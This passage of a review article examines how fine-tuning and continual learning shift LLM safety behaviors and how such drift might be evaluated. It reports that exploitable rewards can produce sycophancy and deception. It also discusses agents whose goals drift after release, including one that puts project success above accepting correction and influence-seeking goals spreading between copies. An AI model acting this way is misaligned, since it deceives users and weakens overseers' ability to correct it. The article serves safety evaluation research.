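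Here D_KL measures how far the model's next-word probabilities, π_θ, have moved from the starting model's, π_ref. A larger β makes movement more costly.

The third method is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which gives the model no solutions to copy. The model writes 16 answers to each problem and a program scores them. Each answer then gets a weight that depends on how it compares with the rest of its group:

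$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

R_i is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If 4 of 16 math answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

### Which behaviors moved

With four models and 15 behaviors, there are 60 comparisons with the starting models, each averaged over the two tasks.

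| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change, in points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Changed | 18 | 3 |
| Unchanged, within 5 points | 32 | 47 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

Supervised fine-tuning changed safety and controllability scores the most, and it also changed factuality scores much more than reinforcement learning did. Individual comparisons ranged from −26.0 to +18.4 points. The three changes under reinforcement learning were all in Llama-3.1-8B, which got better at refusing disguised requests and endorsed fewer stereotypes but invented more facts.

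Under supervised fine-tuning, scores rose in 28 comparisons, fell in 30 and stayed the same in two, and the average gain was about as large as the average loss. A signed average like TRACE's deltas would hide most of these changes because the gains and losses would cancel out. It is also unclear whether a higher or lower acceptance rate is better for corrigibility, because Elcock and colleagues describe corrigibility as accepting modification but list a lower rate as better.

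The five-point margin is also too wide for rare but serious failures. A model whose rate of harmful answers tripled from 1% to 3% could count as unchanged. On the smaller tests, the margin may be too narrow to give a clear result even if nothing has changed, because comparing two rates near 50% on 250 prompts each leaves an uncertainty of about nine points either way.

Reinforcement learning seems to do much less damage here, but supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate four times as high for math and twice as high for programming, and made more than twice as many weight updates on both tasks. Joshi and colleagues found that settings like these can determine how much old ability a model loses. Elcock and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and task once, and their tables and charts don't show how much each run learned. A fair comparison would match the methods on task performance.

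The result also depends on good rewards, such as whether a math answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Elcock and colleagues note that in other work, rewards a model can exploit have led to sycophancy and deception.

### What the penalty preserves

They tried the penalty on the two models with 3 billion parameters, using finer-grained scores, which gave 112 comparisons.

| Penalty strength (β) | Average size of change | Changed | Unchanged | Unclear |
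|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The weakest penalty had almost no effect, while the strongest halved the average change. The published totals combine all behaviors, so they don't show which ones the penalty protected best. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the finer-grained scores moved by an average of 8.76 points across all four models. If both averages cover the same measures, the penalty was tested on the two models that had drifted less.

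The penalty pulls a model back towards its starting behavior whether the change was harmful or beneficial. Training on the starting model's scores had a similar effect on Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral. Without task scores for these runs, it is also unclear how much of the benefit came from learning less math.

### Drift during training and inside the model

Supervised fine-tuning changed different behaviors at different speeds. Qwen2.5-3B's instruction-following score had fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint of its math training and 11.8 points by the end. Sycophancy got worse at first and then partly recovered. Under reinforcement learning, most scores stayed close to their starting values throughout. Elcock and colleagues conclude that stopping early is unlikely to prevent the drift, since much of it can occur by the time the model has learned the task.

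They also looked for the changes in the models' activations. For seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking, they averaged the activations with and without the behavior, as for the refusal direction, and compared the distance between the two averages before and after training:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{trained}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{start}}}$$

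A ratio below 1 means the averages have moved closer together, so the model separates the two kinds of example less sharply. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the ratio for several concepts, notably refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved it. With the penalty, Qwen2.5-3B's refusal ratio after math training was 0.87 at β = 0.05 and 0.92 at higher values of β.

Changes in distance tracked changes in behavior for all seven concepts. The correlation was 0.81 for refusal and ranged in magnitude from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking. The activations kept moving away from their starting point while some behaviors recovered, which suggests that the recovery wasn't a simple return to the original state.

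Elcock and colleagues' measure seems more promising than how far the refusal direction turned, which didn't separate Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's safest and least safe versions of Mistral. But that safest version had trained on refusals and none of Elcock and colleagues' models had, so they haven't tested their measure under the same conditions. Their correlations also come from only four starting models, and those for sycophancy and power-seeking are negative, so a developer would need behavioral tests to learn whether a higher value is a good or bad sign.

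Each model learned either math or programming, never one after the other, so the study can't show whether drift builds up over a sequence of tasks. This is hard to guess because the drift went in mixed directions. If each of eight tasks moved a behavior by 5 points in a random direction, the typical total would be about 14 points, compared with 40 if every task moved it the same way. Running these tests after each task in TRACE would show which case is closer.

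### When the old preference should give way

All these measures treat the starting model's behavior as something to preserve, but sometimes developers want to change it. *Beyond Static Models*, the March 2026 survey, separates *alignment forgetting*, in which a model loses good behavior it once had, from *alignment conflict*, in which two norms both apply but are incompatible. It reports that most methods address only forgetting, and that no dedicated benchmark for continual alignment includes conflicting norms.

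Backward transfer would give misleading results on a benchmark where new rules replace old ones. Suppose a company first teaches a model to answer legal questions in detail, then decides that it should refer people to a lawyer. A model that follows the second rule scores badly on tests of the first, which counts as forgetting under the formula. The test set would have to specify which rule applies to each prompt, and some rules might apply only in one country or to one group of users.

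The survey lists one set of existing benchmarks for learning preferences in sequence, from *COPR* (2023) and the revised *COPR* (2024), and describes it as small and not yet widely used. According to the survey, the set has six tasks in two suites. The first suite changes the kind of task at each stage, with three tasks drawn from HH-RLHF (a collection of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue), summaries of Reddit posts, and IMDB film reviews. The second suite changes the subject area.

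COPR is also a training method. People rank several replies to each prompt, and the method turns the ranks into evenly spaced rewards, r. It then sets a target for how probable each reply should be relative to the others:

$$P^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{old}}(y'|x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

With two replies, the rewards are +0.5 and −0.5. If the old model, π_old, gave both the same probability and β is 1, the targets are about 73% and 27%. DPO instead keeps pushing the two probabilities apart, so *COPR* argues that replaying old examples with DPO overfits them. It stores some old prompts with their fixed targets and increases a penalty whenever the model moves too far from those targets.

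In the 2023 results, one version of the method averaged 0.863 on the three tasks at the end of the sequence, with backward transfer of +0.006. Elastic weight consolidation averaged 0.817, with backward transfer of −0.026. Even with a plain penalty on weight changes, scores fell by only 0.028, so these tasks hardly interfere with each other. The suite is therefore an easy test of forgetting, and it doesn't test how a method handles conflict. Fixed targets from earlier stages would also hold a model to an outdated norm unless someone removed them.

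### Long conversations, persistent users and tools

Single-prompt tests, however many behaviors they cover, leave out the extended conversations people have with these models. In May 2026, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues pointed out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that chat models can become less accurate and easier to talk out of refusing as a conversation grows, even with no change to their weights. TRACE's tasks all consist of one prompt and one answer. After training on them, a model could give a first reply as good as before but hold its position less well by the tenth, and a single-prompt test would not detect the change.

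Fixed prompts also understate the effect of a person who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 18%. At 5% per attempt, it would be 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, but a rise of four percentage points after fine-tuning could matter much more than it appears. Guo and colleagues tested SafeAnchor against an automated attack that adapts to the model, while Elcock and colleagues used three fixed disguises.

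An agent with tools can cause harm even when the request is harmless. For example, an agent asked to tidy a folder might delete the wrong records. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat tools and permissions separately from a model's general abilities and tendencies, because the effects of tools and permissions depend on the situation. Testing these effects requires a simulated workplace where the researcher can check what the agent did.

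### Changes in goals after release

The hardest gap to test concerns goals. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of LessWrong posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes lasting updates while in use. These updates can be changes to its weights or notes that it saves and reads later. Coding agents already do this in a simple way.

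The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways in which such an agent's goals might change:

- *Training on the job.* Developers choose training material carefully before release. After release, the agent learns from whatever work it gets, and some work rewards bad habits. People in sales may become more manipulative over time, for example.
- *Reflection.* An agent that plans well will sometimes question a subgoal, and may go on to question the goal behind it. Conflicts between being helpful and being harmless could prompt this, as could a situation that its training never covered. It might settle the matter by adopting a simpler, broader value, and a saved conclusion would carry over to later work.
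- *Spread between copies.* If many copies share a memory, one copy's new goal can reach the others. Goals that involve gaining influence may spread best, because they give a copy a reason to pass them on.

These could build on one another. A bad habit learned at work might become a general goal through reflection, then spread.

A refusal test could miss all of this. An agent might still decline every request in HarmBench while putting its project's success above accepting correction, which would show only when the two conflicted. Testing before release would also reveal less, since the agent in use may have months of memories that are hard to imitate in advance. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 article from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, adds that learning on the job could overwrite safety training.

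How serious this is depends heavily on the kind of update. The third post expresses much less concern about agents that store what they learn as readable text, or that can't change much from the version developers tested. Readable memories could even help by giving monitors more to inspect. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents without such limits to the public, but open-source developers will probably do so once the technology is common.

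The key question is whether agents will reflect on their main goals and change them as a result. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the fourth post, takes seriously two reasons this might not happen: agents may reflect only on how to do things, and good training before release may give them motives that survive reflection. In a small survey reported in *Perspectives on continual learning*, 8 of 9 respondents expected these agents to reflect on their goals, but only 3 of 7 expected this to cause significant goal drift in the first agents able to transform the economy.

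Training on the job is the best-supported route. In Elcock and colleagues' study, training on two ordinary tasks was enough to change controllability scores, although those scores are based on choices between written options. The case for reflection as a route is still mostly conceptual, and the fourth post lists experiments on it as future work.

### The case for keeping refusal tests

Refusal tests have the practical advantage of giving developers a number to compare from month to month, which concerns about hidden goals don't provide. Anyone can send the same 400 requests to a model before and after an update, and another group can repeat the test on a different model. The judge may be unreliable, but others can check its verdicts.

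Pacchiardi and colleagues rely on the same advantage. They want researchers to put learning agents through long simulated histories, pausing the learning at intervals to run ordinary benchmarks. They would then train a second system to predict how an agent's behavior will change. They concede that this may fail if tiny differences in experience grow into large ones, or if a rare history leads to behavior that never appeared in the simulations.

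Elcock and colleagues want predictions because nobody can run a full set of tests after every update when each user's copy learns separately. But in the TRACE and SafeAnchor sequences, a developer trains a model only a handful of times and can repeat a fixed set of tests after each round. Those tests could cover all 15 of Elcock and colleagues' behaviors.

Some tests of a model's goals could be just as repeatable. The fourth post suggests training a model to pursue different goals in two settings, then placing it in a situation where both goals apply and it has to choose. In another proposal, a model revises a list of principles and passes it to a fresh copy to revise, and so on until the copies stop making changes. Researchers could run either test on the starting model and again after each task, using the same situations or the same initial list each time.
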